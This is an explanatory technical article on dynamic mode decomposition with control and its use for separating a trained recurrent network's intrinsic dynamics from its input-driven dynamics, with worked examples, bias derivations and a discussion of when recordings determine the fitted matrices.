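# Dynamic mode decomposition with control for separating intrinsic from input-driven dynamics in trained neural networks

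## Recurrent networks as systems with a memory and an input

Dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc) describes a system that changes partly on its own and partly in response to outside input. It requires recordings of both the input at each time step and the system's state, the vector of numbers that the system carries from one step to the next. From these recordings, DMDc estimates two matrices. The matrix A describes how the state would evolve without input (the intrinsic dynamics), and B describes how the input directly changes the state. The input-driven dynamics consist of the input's immediate effects through B and its later effects through A.

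*Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2014) introduced the method for complex systems under external control, using the spread of a disease during vaccination as a motivating example. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) applied a variant to artificial neural networks that had learned by trial and error. Only a handful of papers have applied such methods to trained artificial networks so far, and the networks they study are small.

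### The network as an update rule

A recurrent neural network suits this treatment because it already is a rule for getting from one state to the next. In its plainest form the rule reads

h(t) = tanh( R h(t−1) + W u(t) + b )

Here h(t) is the hidden state, a list with one number for each unit of the network, and u(t) is the current input. Training sets the recurrent weights R, the input weights W and the offset b, which then stay fixed. The function tanh keeps each unit's value between −1 and 1. Without the term R h(t−1), the network would be feedforward and would always give the same output for the same input. That term carries the effect of earlier inputs forward, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

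Reinforcement learning trains such a network as an agent, a system whose outputs are actions in some environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, acts, and collects a reward, which is a single number. Nobody supplies the correct action. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward the agent can expect. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the source of a smell. Each agent has a recurrent layer of 64 units that feeds two small networks, an actor and a critic. The actor implements the policy by turning the hidden state into actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which only matters during training.

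The analyst partly decides what counts as the agent's input. The odour-tracking agents receive three numbers per step, two for the wind and one for the local odour concentration. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) instead defines the input as the current observation together with the agent's previous action and previous reward.

### Why the agent needs a memory

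The odour-tracking agent needs memory because it sees very little of its world at each step. Wind breaks the plume into separate packets, so the concentration reading is zero most of the time, and the agent can't tell from a zero reading whether it left the plume a moment ago or long before. The right action depends on how long ago it lost the plume. Just after losing the scent, it makes sense to move across the wind and look for the plume's edge. After a second or more without odour, the trained agents switch to a wider spiralling or weaving search.

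Singh and colleagues tested how much memory matters by training feedforward networks on the same task with a fixed window of past observations. The recurrent agents outperformed them in every wind condition, most clearly in the hardest ones. Among the feedforward networks, a longer window helped considerably when the wind kept turning. The recurrent agents' hidden state also carried information that no single observation contains, such as the time since the last contact with odour. When Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agents' actions, this elapsed time was always among the two most useful features. They call these importance estimates approximate because the features are correlated, but the estimates are consistent with the recurrent agents' advantage.

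Two agents in the same odour plume can respond differently to a whiff. One holds a memory of the smell, because the whiff changes its hidden state and the change fades over the next few seconds. The other reacts to the whiff and returns to its resting state a step or two later. In a dense plume, where a new packet arrives every few steps, recordings of their activity may look much alike because fresh odour keeps driving both networks. Their activity differs only in the gaps between packets. Telling the two apart therefore requires working out how much of a change in a network's activity is due to its own recurrence and how much is due to its input.

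The question also applies to systems other than odour agents. Huang and colleagues point out that most systems of interest in neuroscience and machine learning receive signals from outside, and that these signals can depend on what the system has just done. For example, the air an agent smells depends on which way it turned.

### A linear model and its eigenvalues

DMDc approaches the question with the simplest model that has a place for both contributions:

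x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

If the network is the system under study, x is its hidden state. With 64 units and three inputs, A is a 64 × 64 matrix and B is a 64 × 3 matrix. Here u(t) is the input that arrives between x(t) and x(t+1), which would be numbered t+1 in the network's update rule above. Misaligning the recorded states and inputs by one step would attribute each change in state to the wrong input.

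Applying the model twice shows how an input lives on:

x(t+2) = A²x(t) + AB u(t) + B u(t+1)

The most recent input affects the state only through the input matrix B. The input before it has also passed once through the state matrix A, so how long the effect of an input, such as a whiff of odor, lasts in the state depends on A, even though the input came from outside the network.

The eigenvalues of A summarise how long things last. An eigenvector of A is a direction in which A only stretches or shrinks the state, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so at each step. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation within a plane. Their size gives growth or decay, and their angle gives the speed of rotation. Starting from a state of size 1 and with no input:

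- λ = 0.9 is a decay, to 0.35 after ten steps.
- λ = 1.05 is growth, to 2.65 after twenty steps.
- λ = −0.8 flips the sign at every step while the size shrinks: 1, −0.8, 0.64.
- A pair of size 0.95 at angles of plus and minus 30 degrees is an oscillation that comes round every twelve steps and keeps 54% of its size each time.

For a decaying direction, the eigenvalue's magnitude |λ| sets a timescale, τ = 1/|ln|λ||, which is the number of steps a disturbance takes to fall to about 37% of its initial size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 steps.

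Dynamic mode decomposition with control fits A and B even though the weights R and W of an artificial network can be read directly, because the tanh nonlinearity makes the effective strength of the recurrence depend on the network's state. A unit whose activation is near 0 passes on small changes almost in full, while a unit at 0.95 passes on only about a tenth of them.

The raw weights can be misleading, as they are for the odour agents. After training, R had at least one real eigenvalue above 1 in all five of the agents that Singh and colleagues analysed. In a linear system, activity would then grow without limit, but in these networks tanh caps every unit. In the preprint of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), Singh, van Breugel and colleagues linearised the network at every step of six episodes, with the input set to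 zero, and averaged the timescales of the decaying directions. For one agent, the five longest were 56.5, 13.0, 7.7, 6.8 and 5.8 steps. At 25 steps per second, one direction was fairly slow, with a timescale of a little over two seconds, and the many others were fast, at about half a second or less.

That procedure needs the network's equations and gives a different matrix at every step. A fit to recordings gives one A and one B for all the data, and it also works when the weights can't be measured, as in an animal's brain. However, a single pair of matrices then has to approximate a network whose behaviour changes with its state.

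### Fitting a matrix to recordings

Leave the input aside for a moment and suppose that only the state was recorded, as m snapshots x₁ to xₘ. Put all but the last into a matrix X, one snapshot per column, and all but the first into a second matrix X′. Each column of X′ is then what the same column of X turned into one step later, and the task is to find the A for which AX comes closest to X′. Least squares defines "closest" as the smallest sum of squared errors over all entries of X′ − AX. A solution is

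A = X′X†

where X† is the pseudoinverse of X. An ordinary inverse exists only for square matrices with no redundant columns, and X is hardly ever that. A 300-step episode of a 64-unit network gives an X with 64 rows and 299 columns.

The pseudoinverse comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a product of three:

X = UΣV*

The columns of U are orthogonal directions in the state space, and the rows of V* give the recording's time course along each direction. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much of the recording lies along each direction. The pseudoinverse is X† = VΣ⁻¹U*, where Σ⁻¹ contains the reciprocals of the nonzero singular values.

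Inverting the singular values can also amplify noise. If they are 10, 3 and 0.01, their inverses are 0.1, 0.33 and 100, so the direction in which the system hardly moved gets the largest weight, and any noise the recording had in that direction is multiplied by 100. The usual remedy is truncation, which keeps only the r largest singular values. QuantEcon's *VARs and DMDs*, a chapter of economics lecture notes, describes this step as replacing X in the least-squares formula with its best rank-r approximation.

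The activity of trained networks can often be truncated to a few directions. In the odour agents, five to eight directions accounted for 90% of the variance of all 64 units. But choosing r takes judgement. Colbrook (2023) says in his review, *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms*, that analysts often choose it by rule of thumb, and that directions with little energy can matter for control. A faint but long-lasting trace of an odour could well lie in one of these directions.

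### From fluid flows to dynamic modes

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) combines this fit with an eigenvalue analysis of the result. It comes from fluid dynamics, where Schmid and Sesterhenn (2008) presented it in *Dynamic Mode Decomposition of numerical and experimental data*, a talk at a meeting of the American Physical Society. They argued that existing techniques for finding the important structures in a flow needed a model equation, explicitly or implicitly, so the techniques worked on simulations and experimenters had nothing comparable. They proposed extracting the structures directly from measured flow fields.

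The full paper, Schmid (2010), *Dynamic mode decomposition of numerical and experimental data*, followed two years later and applied the method to four flows: a plane channel, a cavity, the wake behind a flexible membrane and a jet passing between two cylinders. Henningson (2010), in *Description of complex flow behaviour using global dynamic modes*, a commentary in the same volume, highlights the membrane example. The membrane was a sheet of latex in a U-shaped steel frame, and cameras tracked the motion of the fluid behind it. DMD found one distinct frequency, associated with a pattern of large vortices that neither grew nor decayed much. Schmid then ordered the same data by position along the stream instead of by time, and the second analysis agreed with the first. This agreement is reassuring for a method that uses no equations of motion, although both analyses relied on DMD.

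A snapshot of a flow can contain a million numbers, so the matrix A would have a million rows and columns, which is impractical to compute. DMD avoids this by using the SVD. The standard version works as follows.

1. Compute the SVD of X and keep the r largest singular values, with the matching columns of U and V.
2. Form the small matrix Ã = U*X′VΣ⁻¹, which has only r rows and columns and describes how the state moves within the r directions kept.
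3. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ã.
4. Turn each eigenvector w back into a pattern over the full state, φ = X′VΣ⁻¹w.

The patterns φ are the dynamic modes. Each has one eigenvalue, which sets the rate at which it grows, decays or oscillates. In a fluid flow, a mode is a spatial arrangement of vortices that pulses at one frequency. In a recurrent network, it would be a pattern of activity across units that rises or fades as a whole.

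The standard justification for applying a linear model to nonlinear systems, such as fluids and networks with tanh units, is the Koopman operator, introduced by Bernard Koopman in 1931. It acts on measurements of the state x, which are functions g(x) called observables, rather than on the state itself. If the state evolves as x(t+1) = F(x(t)), the Koopman operator K turns each observable g into the same observable measured one step later: (Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

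K is linear even when F is not, because the next value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their next values. For example, the rule x(t+1) = x(t)² is nonlinear, but for positive x the logarithm of x doubles at every step, so the dynamics of that measurement are linear with eigenvalue 2. According to Colbrook, Rowley and colleagues recognized in 2009 that DMD approximates the spectrum of K from data, which gave people a reason to trust DMD on nonlinear flows.

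This justification has limits. K acts on infinitely many functions, and a finite matrix captures it exactly only if some finite set of measurements evolves without needing any from outside the set. Colbrook remarks that DMD papers often assume this without saying so, and sometimes wrongly. For the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos, K's only eigenvalue on the attractor is the trivial one that belongs to a constant. Plain DMD also uses only the raw coordinates of the state as its measurements, and these may not include anything like the logarithm in the example. The Koopman operator therefore makes it reasonable to try a linear model of a nonlinear network, but how well the model fits has to be checked against the data.

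### No place for an input

The Koopman argument and DMD both assume a system that runs without external input. DMD uses the model x(t+1) = A x(t), so A has to account for every change in the state, including changes caused by external input. Proctor and colleagues state that when a system is under external control, DMD cannot produce an input-output model, and the forcing corrupts the modes and dynamics it does produce.

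A network with one unit shows how an input can distort the eigenvalue that DMD estimates. If the unit has a recurrent weight of 0.95 and receives a single pulse of odour of size 1, its activity jumps to 1 and then falls by 5% per step, and DMD correctly returns an eigenvalue of 0.95. A unit with a recurrent weight of only 0.1 loses nearly all its activity within two steps of a pulse. But if it receives an odour that starts at 1 and fades by 5% per step, its activity runs 1, 1.05, 1.01, 0.96 and then also falls by about 5% per step. The least-squares fit to this second recording gives an eigenvalue of 0.96. Because the slow decay comes from the odour, this eigenvalue implies a timescale of more than 20 steps, even though the unit's own timescale is less than half a step.

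These two units pose the same problem as the memory agent and the reactive agent, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would help DMD tell the units apart. If the odour is also recorded, they are easy to separate, because the first unit stays active after the input ends, while the second unit's activity follows its input.

Simulations with larger models support the same conclusion. *BRAID* (2025) describes a nonlinear model of brain activity and behaviour that accounts for measured inputs. In three simulated systems with known eigenvalues, it recovered those eigenvalues with smaller error than DPAD, a nonlinear model that ignores the input. The model's developers designed these systems themselves, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real data. BRAID also outperformed two linear models that included the input in the same simulations, which is directly relevant to DMDc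 because it is also linear.

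## Dynamic mode decomposition with control, 2014–2016

Suppose a health ministry has monthly counts of measles cases and vaccinated children in every district, and cases fall for ten years. Fitting DMD to the case counts alone would return decaying modes, which would suggest that measles was dying out by itself. But the vaccine may have caused the whole decline, and the ministry can't stop vaccinating to find out.

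Proctor and colleagues wanted to learn from records of this kind both how the disease would spread if nobody intervened and what each intervention does. Anyone planning a vaccination campaign needs to know both. Proctor worked at the Institute for Disease Modeling in Bellevue, Washington, which probably explains the choice of example. The method had to work without equations, because epidemiologists have many competing models of disease. It also had to produce a small model even when the state has thousands of entries, because many techniques for designing a controller become too slow on large models. Proctor and colleagues circulated a draft in September 2014, and the *SIAM Journal on Applied Dynamical Systems* published the paper in March 2016.

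### Adding the input to the fit

DMDc keeps the least-squares fit of DMD, with the same snapshot matrices X and X′, and adds a third matrix for the recorded inputs. This matrix is called Υ, a capital upsilon, which keeps the letter U free for the SVD. For an odour agent with 64 units and three inputs, Υ has three rows, and each of its columns holds the input that arrived just after the state in the same column of X. The model for all transitions at once is

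X′ ≈ AX + BΥ

The next step is to stack X on top of Υ. The stacked matrix Ω has 67 rows, and each of its columns lists everything that could have influenced the next state. With A and B side by side in one 64 × 67 matrix, the model becomes

X′ ≈ [A B] Ω

This has the same form as the DMD problem, so it has the same kind of solution:

[A B] = X′Ω†

The first 64 columns of the result are A and the last three are B. A single fit estimates both, using the states and the inputs together to account for the same changes. Fitting A first and then fitting B to the residuals would give a worse answer, because A would already include part of the input's effect.

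As in DMD, the pseudoinverse comes from a truncated SVD. Write Ω ≈ UΣV* and keep the p largest singular values. The matrix U now has 67 rows, of which the first 64 refer to units of the network and the last three to inputs. Cutting U between them gives an upper block U₁ and a lower block U₂, and with these the two matrices are

A = X′VΣ⁻¹U₁*

B = X′VΣ⁻¹U₂*

For a 64-unit network the work could end here. For a fluid flow, A would be too large, so DMDc, like DMD, needs a reduced space for the state. DMD used the columns of U as the axes of that space. In DMDc those columns mix states with inputs, so they can't describe the state alone. Proctor and colleagues therefore compute a second SVD, of X′, and keep its r leading left singular vectors as the columns of a matrix P. (Huang and colleagues take these directions from X instead, which holds all the same snapshots except one.) The reduced matrices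 are

Ã = P*AP

B̃ = P*B

and they describe how the r coordinates z = P*x evolve: z(t+1) = Ãz(t) + B̃u(t). Large problems never require the full A, because multiplying the factors in a suitable order gives Ã directly.

The last step is to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ã. Each eigenvector w gives a dynamic mode φ = APw, and its eigenvalue describes how the mode would evolve if the input stopped.

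The analyst chooses both p and r. Normally p is larger, because the stacked matrix represents the inputs as well as the state. The documentation of PyDMD, a Python package for these methods, recommends keeping at least as many directions for Ω as for the state.

Sometimes the analyst already knows B, for example from the design of a machine. Then there is no need to stack anything. Subtracting the known effect of the input leaves X′ − BΥ, and an ordinary DMD fit to the remainder gives

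A = (X′ − BΥ)X†

If the input is zero throughout, this formula is the same as that of DMD. In a trained network, the input weights W can be a poor estimate of B because tanh weakens the effect of an input on any unit close to saturation. The recurrent weights have the same problem, so the useful case for networks is the one that estimates both matrices from the recordings.

### Four time steps by hand

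A system with one state variable and one input is small enough to fit by hand. Let the true rule be

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t)

so that A is the number 0.5 and B is the number 1. The system starts at x(0) = 0 and receives the inputs 1, 0, −1 and 2.

| t | x(t) | u(t) | x(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 2 | 1.625 |

DMD uses only the second and fourth columns of the table. With a single state variable, its least-squares estimate is the sum of the products x(t)x(t+1) divided by the sum of the squares x(t)²:

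a = −1.09375 / 1.8125 = −0.60

The true value is 0.5, so even the sign is wrong. An analyst who trusted this number would conclude that, without input, the system's value changes sign at every step, when it actually halves each time.

DMDc uses the third column as well. Least squares with two unknowns gives two equations, one from multiplying each transition by x(t) and adding up, the other from multiplying by u(t) and adding up:

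1.8125 a − 2 b = −1.09375

−2 a + 6 b = 5

The solution, a = 0.5 and b = 1, is exactly right because the recording contains no noise and the true system has the form that DMDc assumes.

If the same system starts at x(0) = 2 and receives the same four inputs, its states are 2, 2, 1, −0.5 and 1.75. DMDc again returns 0.5 and 1. The sum of products is now 4.625 and the sum of squares is 9.25, so DMD also returns the correct value, 0.5. This shows that an input does not always make DMD fail.

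### The bias of DMD

The difference between the two runs lies in how the inputs line up with the states. Replace x(t+1) in the DMD estimate by what the true rule says it is, a x(t) + b u(t). The estimate becomes

Σ x(t)[a x(t) + b u(t)] / Σ x(t)² = a + b · Σxu / Σx²

The second term is the bias. It depends on the strength b of the input and on the sum Σxu, which measures how strongly the input and the state tend to share a sign. In the first run, the input was −1 when the state was 0.5, and 2 when the state was −0.75. The sum is therefore −2, the bias is −2/1.8125 = −1.10, and 0.5 − 1.10 gives the −0.60 that DMD found. In the second run, the products are 2, 0, −1 and −1, which add up to zero, so there is no bias.

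The input and the state of the second run are uncorrelated in this sense, although the usual correlation coefficient would be negative because it subtracts the means first. The formula does not subtract the means, so a constant input also biases DMD whenever the average state differs from zero. The offset b in a recurrent network's update rule acts as such an input. One remedy is to add a row of ones to Υ, which gives the offset its own column in B.

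With many state variables the same substitution gives

X′X† = (AX + BΥ)X† = A + BΥX†

provided that the recording moves in every direction of the state space, so that XX† is the identity. The factor ΥX† is the matrix that best predicts the current input from the current state, in the least-squares sense. DMD therefore attributes to A whatever part of the input the state happens to predict. Huang and colleagues work out the difference between the two methods from the other side, starting with the DMDc solution, and their correction also vanishes when the products of states and inputs sum to zero.

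In a recording much longer than four time steps, the products cancel if each input averages zero and is independent of earlier inputs, because the state x(t) contains only past inputs. Most natural inputs don't meet these conditions. Odour that is present now was probably present a moment ago, so the current odour resembles the trace of past odour in the state.

A standard model of such an input has a correlation of ρ between neighbouring steps, ρ² between inputs two steps apart, and so on. Let its mean be 0 and its mean square be s. In a long recording of a stable system with one state variable, the averages that enter the bias are

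mean of xu = b s ρ / (1 − aρ)

mean of x² = b² s (1 + aρ) / [(1 − a²)(1 − aρ)]

Putting these into the formula makes b and s cancel, and the DMD estimate approaches

(a + ρ) / (1 + aρ)

If the system keeps half its activity at each step (a = 0.5) and the input is slow (ρ = 0.9), DMD estimates a as 0.97. That corresponds to a timescale of about 28 steps, while the system's own timescale is 1.4 steps.

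The formula is also symmetric in a and ρ, so a system with a = 0.9 driven by a faster input with ρ = 0.5 gives the same 0.97. However long the recording, DMD can't distinguish a network with a long memory and a fast-changing input from one with a short memory and a slow-changing input. This is a one-variable version of the problem of telling the memory agent from the reactive agent when a smell comes and goes. DMDc can separate the two cases because it uses the input's history as well as the state's.

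### When truncation removes the input

The exact recovery in the worked example relied on keeping both singular values of Ω. Suppose the analyst records the same input in units a hundred times larger, so that the readings are 0.01, 0, −0.01 and 0.02. Without truncation, A stays at 0.5 and B becomes 100 to compensate. But the singular values of Ω are now 1.35 and 0.02, and an analyst who discards small singular values as noise would drop the second one. The remaining direction is almost purely the state, so the fit gives an A of −0.60, as DMD would.

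Huang and colleagues warn about a more general version of this problem. The SVD of the stacked matrix gives more weight to whichever of its two parts has larger numbers or more rows, which can bias both A and B. The imbalance grows when the analyst lifts the state (replaces it with a longer vector of functions of it) but leaves the input unchanged, so Huang and colleagues lift the input in a matching way whenever they lift the state. They also suggest separate SVDs for X and Υ, each with its own rank, assuming that states and inputs are only weakly correlated.

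The imbalance is inherent for an odour agent, because 64 rows of unit activity are stacked above three rows of wind and odour. Scaling each input to a similar size before the fit is a simple precaution. Comparing results across several values of p would show whether they depend on that choice.

### The paper's own tests

Proctor and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated systems with known matrices. The first has two state variables:

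x₁(t+1) = 1.5 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.1 x₂(t)

Without input, x₁ grows by half at every step. A controller prevents this by setting the input to u(t) = −x₁(t). Starting from (4, 7), x₁ runs 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, so the recorded system looks stable. The state determines the input exactly, so DMD has a bias of −1 and estimates the coefficient of x₁ as 0.5 instead of 1.5. That value is correct for the system with its controller, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when the controller fails.

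With B supplied, DMDc recovers 1.5 and 0.1 from the four transitions. Subtracting the input's effect from the next states of x₁ gives 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75, each 1.5 times the value of x₁ before that transition. Proctor and colleagues had to supply B because the input is an exact multiple of x₁, so the recording alone isn't enough to separate their effects. Feedback creates this difficulty for any acting agent.

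The same system is much easier to identify when the input varies independently. In *Dynamic mode decomposition with control on a 2D linear system*, a tutorial for another Python package, PyKoopman, the controller sets the first four inputs, and the next five rise from 0 to 5. DMD now overestimates, giving 2.17 instead of 1.5. It also gives a coefficient of about −1 for the effect of x₂ on x₁, which is zero in the true system. DMDc recovers both A and B without being given either.

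Reading the entries of a fitted matrix directly can also be misleading in the tutorial. In the run with B supplied, the fitted A has diagonal entries of 1.09 and 0.51, but its eigenvalues are still 1.5 and 0.1. The entries look wrong because the fit is in reduced coordinates, which are a rotated version of the original ones. A change of coordinates preserves eigenvalues but can change individual entries, so two correct fits can have quite different entries.

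For the second test, Proctor and colleagues generated random stable systems with five state variables and two random inputs, and observed each through 100 measurements. They compared the fitted model with the true one by frequency response, which is how strongly a system passes on an input that oscillates at a given rate. In the case they plot, the two curves coincide. A DMD model has no input, so it has no frequency response to compare. PyKoopman's *Dynamic mode decomposition with control on a high-dimensional linear system* covers a smaller version, with 50 measurements and 30 time steps. It keeps seven directions for the stacked matrix, five for the state and two for the inputs. The fitted matrices again differ from the true ones by a change of coordinates, so the comparison has to use eigenvalues.

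The third test most resembles the epidemic that motivated the method. The state consists of 16,384 values on a 128 × 128 grid, but only five wave patterns are active. Each oscillates at its own frequency and slowly fades. An input acts at one location, as a vaccination campaign might. Proctor and colleagues found that DMDc estimated the eigenvalues more accurately than DMD, and that adding random noise to the inactive patterns made no qualitative difference.

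Colbrook repeated this test with 400 snapshots. His DMDc modes matched the true ones to machine precision. The DMD modes were badly distorted, and some had eigenvalues that implied growth, although every true mode decays. DMD may make this mistake so easily because the true eigenvalues have magnitudes very close to 1. With the damping rates and 100 steps per unit of time used in PyKoopman's *Dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc) for a 128D system*, the magnitudes lie between 0.9993 and 0.9999, so an upward error of less than a thousandth is enough to turn any of these decays into growth.

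These tests favour DMDc because all three systems are linear, the analyst sees the whole state or enough measurements to reconstruct it, and the inputs are known exactly. They confirm that the algorithm finds A and B where a true A and B exist. A tanh network has no single true pair, and results on linear systems can't show how useful the best-fitting pair would be. *Generalizing Koopman Theory to Allow for Inputs and Control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2016) gave the method a theoretical basis for nonlinear systems with inputs.

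### Older ways of fitting inputs and outputs

Engineers could fit models with inputs long before 2014. Proctor and colleagues compare DMDc with two methods aerospace engineers developed for flexible structures. The eigensystem realization algorithm (ERA) uses a system's response to a single sharp pulse and estimates the input matrix B from only the first measurement after that pulse. Observer/Kalman filter identification (OKID) extends ERA to arbitrary inputs and, like DMDc, stacks the inputs with the measurements before fitting.

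The regression at the centre of DMDc already existed, so the method's contribution is mainly the pair of truncated SVDs, which make the regression practical when there are far more measurements than active directions. ERA and OKID address the opposite case, in which a system has more internal variables than sensors, and compensate by stacking measurements from several successive times.

Both situations occur in the study of neural networks. The odour agents have many more recorded units than active directions, which is the situation DMDc was designed for. A recording of a few dozen neurons in an animal's brain is closer to the one ERA and OKID address. Proctor and colleagues also expect DMDc to estimate B more robustly than ERA from noisy data, because every time step contributes to the estimate. This matters when studying an agent, because the experimenter may have only ordinary episodes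 and no clean response to an isolated whiff.

Researchers in fluid dynamics, where DMD began, still use the method. *Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) presents DMDc as a way to get models of complicated flows that are small enough for real-time control.

### Splitting a response

Once A and B are available, the fitted model can divide the state at any moment into contributions. Applying the model repeatedly from x(0) onwards gives

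x(t) = Aᵗx(0) + Σ Aᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏBu(k)

where the sum runs over all inputs from k = 0 to k = t − 1. The first term is what remains of the initial state, and each term of the sum is what remains of one input.

In the second run of the worked example, x(4) was 1.75. The contributions are:

| Source | Size | Factor | Contribution to x(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state x(0) | 2 | 0.5⁴ | 0.125 |
| Input u(0) | 1 | 0.5³ | 0.125 |
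| Input u(1) | 0 | 0.5² | 0 |
| Input u(2) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Input u(3) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The initial state contributes 0.125 and the inputs contribute 1.625. In the first run, x(4) was also 1.625 because the system started at zero, so only the inputs contributed.

The system's own dynamics matter more than the split between an intrinsic 0.125 and an input-driven 1.625 suggests, because A also shaped the input-driven part. If A were 0.9 instead of 0.5, with the same B and inputs, the inputs would contribute 1.83 instead of 1.625, and the contribution of u(0) alone would rise from 0.125 to 0.73.

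The state can also be divided one step at a time, which gives different numbers. In the last step, x(4) = 0.5 x(3) + u(3) = −0.25 + 2. The −0.25 is A times the previous state, which already contained the effects of earlier inputs. It is the sum of 0.125 from the initial state and −0.375 from those inputs. A claim that recurrence contributed a certain share of a network's activity is therefore incomplete without the division used to calculate it.

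The first division also depends on when the recording starts. If the analyst had started recording one step later, the first recorded state would have been x(1) = 2, half of which came from u(0). Under the formula, the initial state would then have accounted for 0.25 of x(4) and the inputs for 1.5, even though the system was the same.

Mankovich, Gavrilov and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations*, address this problem by asking how much of the recorded climate is a response to outside forcing, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, and how much is variability the climate generates itself. They state that DMDc alone does not answer the question. Their model adds a random disturbance ξ to the DMDc equation at every step and starts in the infinitely distant past. If every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in magnitude,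 the initial state no longer has any effect, and two sums remain, one over past forcing and one over past disturbances. The terms in both are multiplied by the same powers of A.

Mankovich and colleagues start the fitted model from zero and run it through a hundred years of forcing before the period they study, so that the arbitrary start no longer matters. They use the model's output as their estimate of the forced response and treat whatever it fails to reproduce as internal variability. They note that this remainder also contains any response to forcing that the analyst left out or measured badly. If the same procedure were applied to a trained network with the plain update rule and complete records of its inputs, the remainder would mostly measure how badly a linear model fits, because such a network has no random disturbance of its own.

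The word "intrinsic" has two easily confused uses. In the climate study, internal variability is one of two time series that add up to the record. In DMDc, intrinsic dynamics refers to the matrix A, an operator that acts on the whole state, including any part produced by earlier inputs. *Modeling of Non-linear Dynamics of Lithium-ion Batteries via Delay-Embedded Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2026) uses the second sense, calling A "the intrinsic operator" and B "the input map".

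The distinction matters for agents because an episode commonly begins with the hidden state at zero. The initial state then contributes nothing in the fitted linear model, and the inputs account for all of the activity, whether the agent remembers a whiff or only reacts to it. The analyst has to compare the two agents' A matrices to tell them apart.

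## When the data determine the split

Comparing two agents' A matrices is useful only if the recordings determine A. Least squares always returns an A and a B, even when a very different pair would fit the same recording equally well. For the fitted pair to be the right one, the input has to vary enough and not simply follow the state, and the analyst has to record all of the input accurately. Linear systems can show how each requirement fails, and because a linear model is correct for them, the failures must come from the data.

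### Inputs that vary too little

Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) again and hold the input at 1. The state settles at 2, and from then on every transition gives the same equation:

2 = 2a + b

The true pair, a = 0.5 and b = 1, satisfies the equation. So do a = 0.9 with b = 0.2, which has a timescale of 9.5 steps, and a = 0 with b = 2, which has no memory. A longer recording yields the same equation at every step, so it doesn't help distinguish between these pairs.

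A recording that began before the state settled would have determined both a and b. Starting from zero, the states are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The first transition gives b = 1, and the second gives a + b = 1.5, so a = 0.5. This works because the state varies, even though the input is still constant.

DMDc stacks the states on top of the inputs in a matrix Ω. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) state in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* that, for noise-free recordings of a linear system, A and B are unique if and only if Ω has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. With n state variables and m inputs, the rank must be n + m, which is 67 for the odour agents.

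Inputs that always move together violate the condition. Suppose a system has two inputs, each with a true coefficient of 1, and the second is always twice the first. The recording then determines only the combined effect, b₁ + 2b₂ = 3. The pseudoinverse gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 1.2. The analyst can't tell from this output that the two numbers are arbitrary.

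Even so, such a recording may answer the analyst's question. Van Waarde and colleagues consider all the systems that could have produced the data, and ask whether they all have the property of interest. With the paired inputs, all these systems have the same A as long as the state varies independently of the inputs, so the data would support a claim about memory but not one about which input matters more. In the settled example, the possible systems include one with a = 1.5 and b = −1, so the data don't even show whether activity fades when the input stops.

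Some routine modelling choices accidentally create redundant rows. Adding a row of ones to the inputs to account for a constant offset makes any other constant input redundant. The row of ones is itself redundant if the inputs use one-hot coding, which represents each action as a list with a 1 for the action taken and zeros elsewhere. The entries of each list add up to 1, so the one-hot rows already sum to the row of ones. Redman (2026) codes agents' actions this way in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*.

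Missing variation in the state affects the estimate of A. If the hidden state starts at zero and the inputs never produce activity in a certain direction, the recording contains no information about how activity in that direction would evolve. The pseudoinverse then gives an A that maps that direction to zero, so any activity there disappears after one time step in the fitted model. The network itself might sustain such activity for a long time if something produced it.

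An experimenter who can choose the input can avoid these failures in advance. Jan Willems and colleagues proved in 2005 that a sufficiently varied input guarantees full rank if the system is controllable, meaning that inputs can drive its state anywhere. As *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) points out, this is surprising because the rank condition also covers the states, which the experimenter doesn't choose directly.

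The required variety is called persistent excitation. An input is persistently exciting of order ℓ if no fixed weighted sum of ℓ consecutive input values is zero throughout the recording. With several inputs, the sum runs over all of them. A nonzero constant input has order 1, because the difference between neighbouring values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, because any two consecutive values determine the next. For recorded states and inputs, the guarantee needs order n + 1, according to *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022).

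This order also sets a minimum length for the recording. The test for order ℓ with m inputs uses a matrix with mℓ rows and, for a recording of T steps, T − ℓ + 1 columns. It needs at least as many columns as rows. For 64 units and three inputs, ℓ is 65, so T must be at least 259. One 300-step episode would be just long enough if the inputs varied freely, but an odour reading that stays at zero for long stretches does not vary freely. If the analyst first reduces the state to eight directions, ℓ drops to 9 and the minimum to 35 steps.

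The requirement is stricter than many systems need. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) proves that when an input falls short of the required order, the recording would be deficient for some controllable system, but not necessarily for the one under study. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) derives a weaker requirement for systems with one input and one output. An analyst who already has the states can skip the lemma and compute the rank of Ω.

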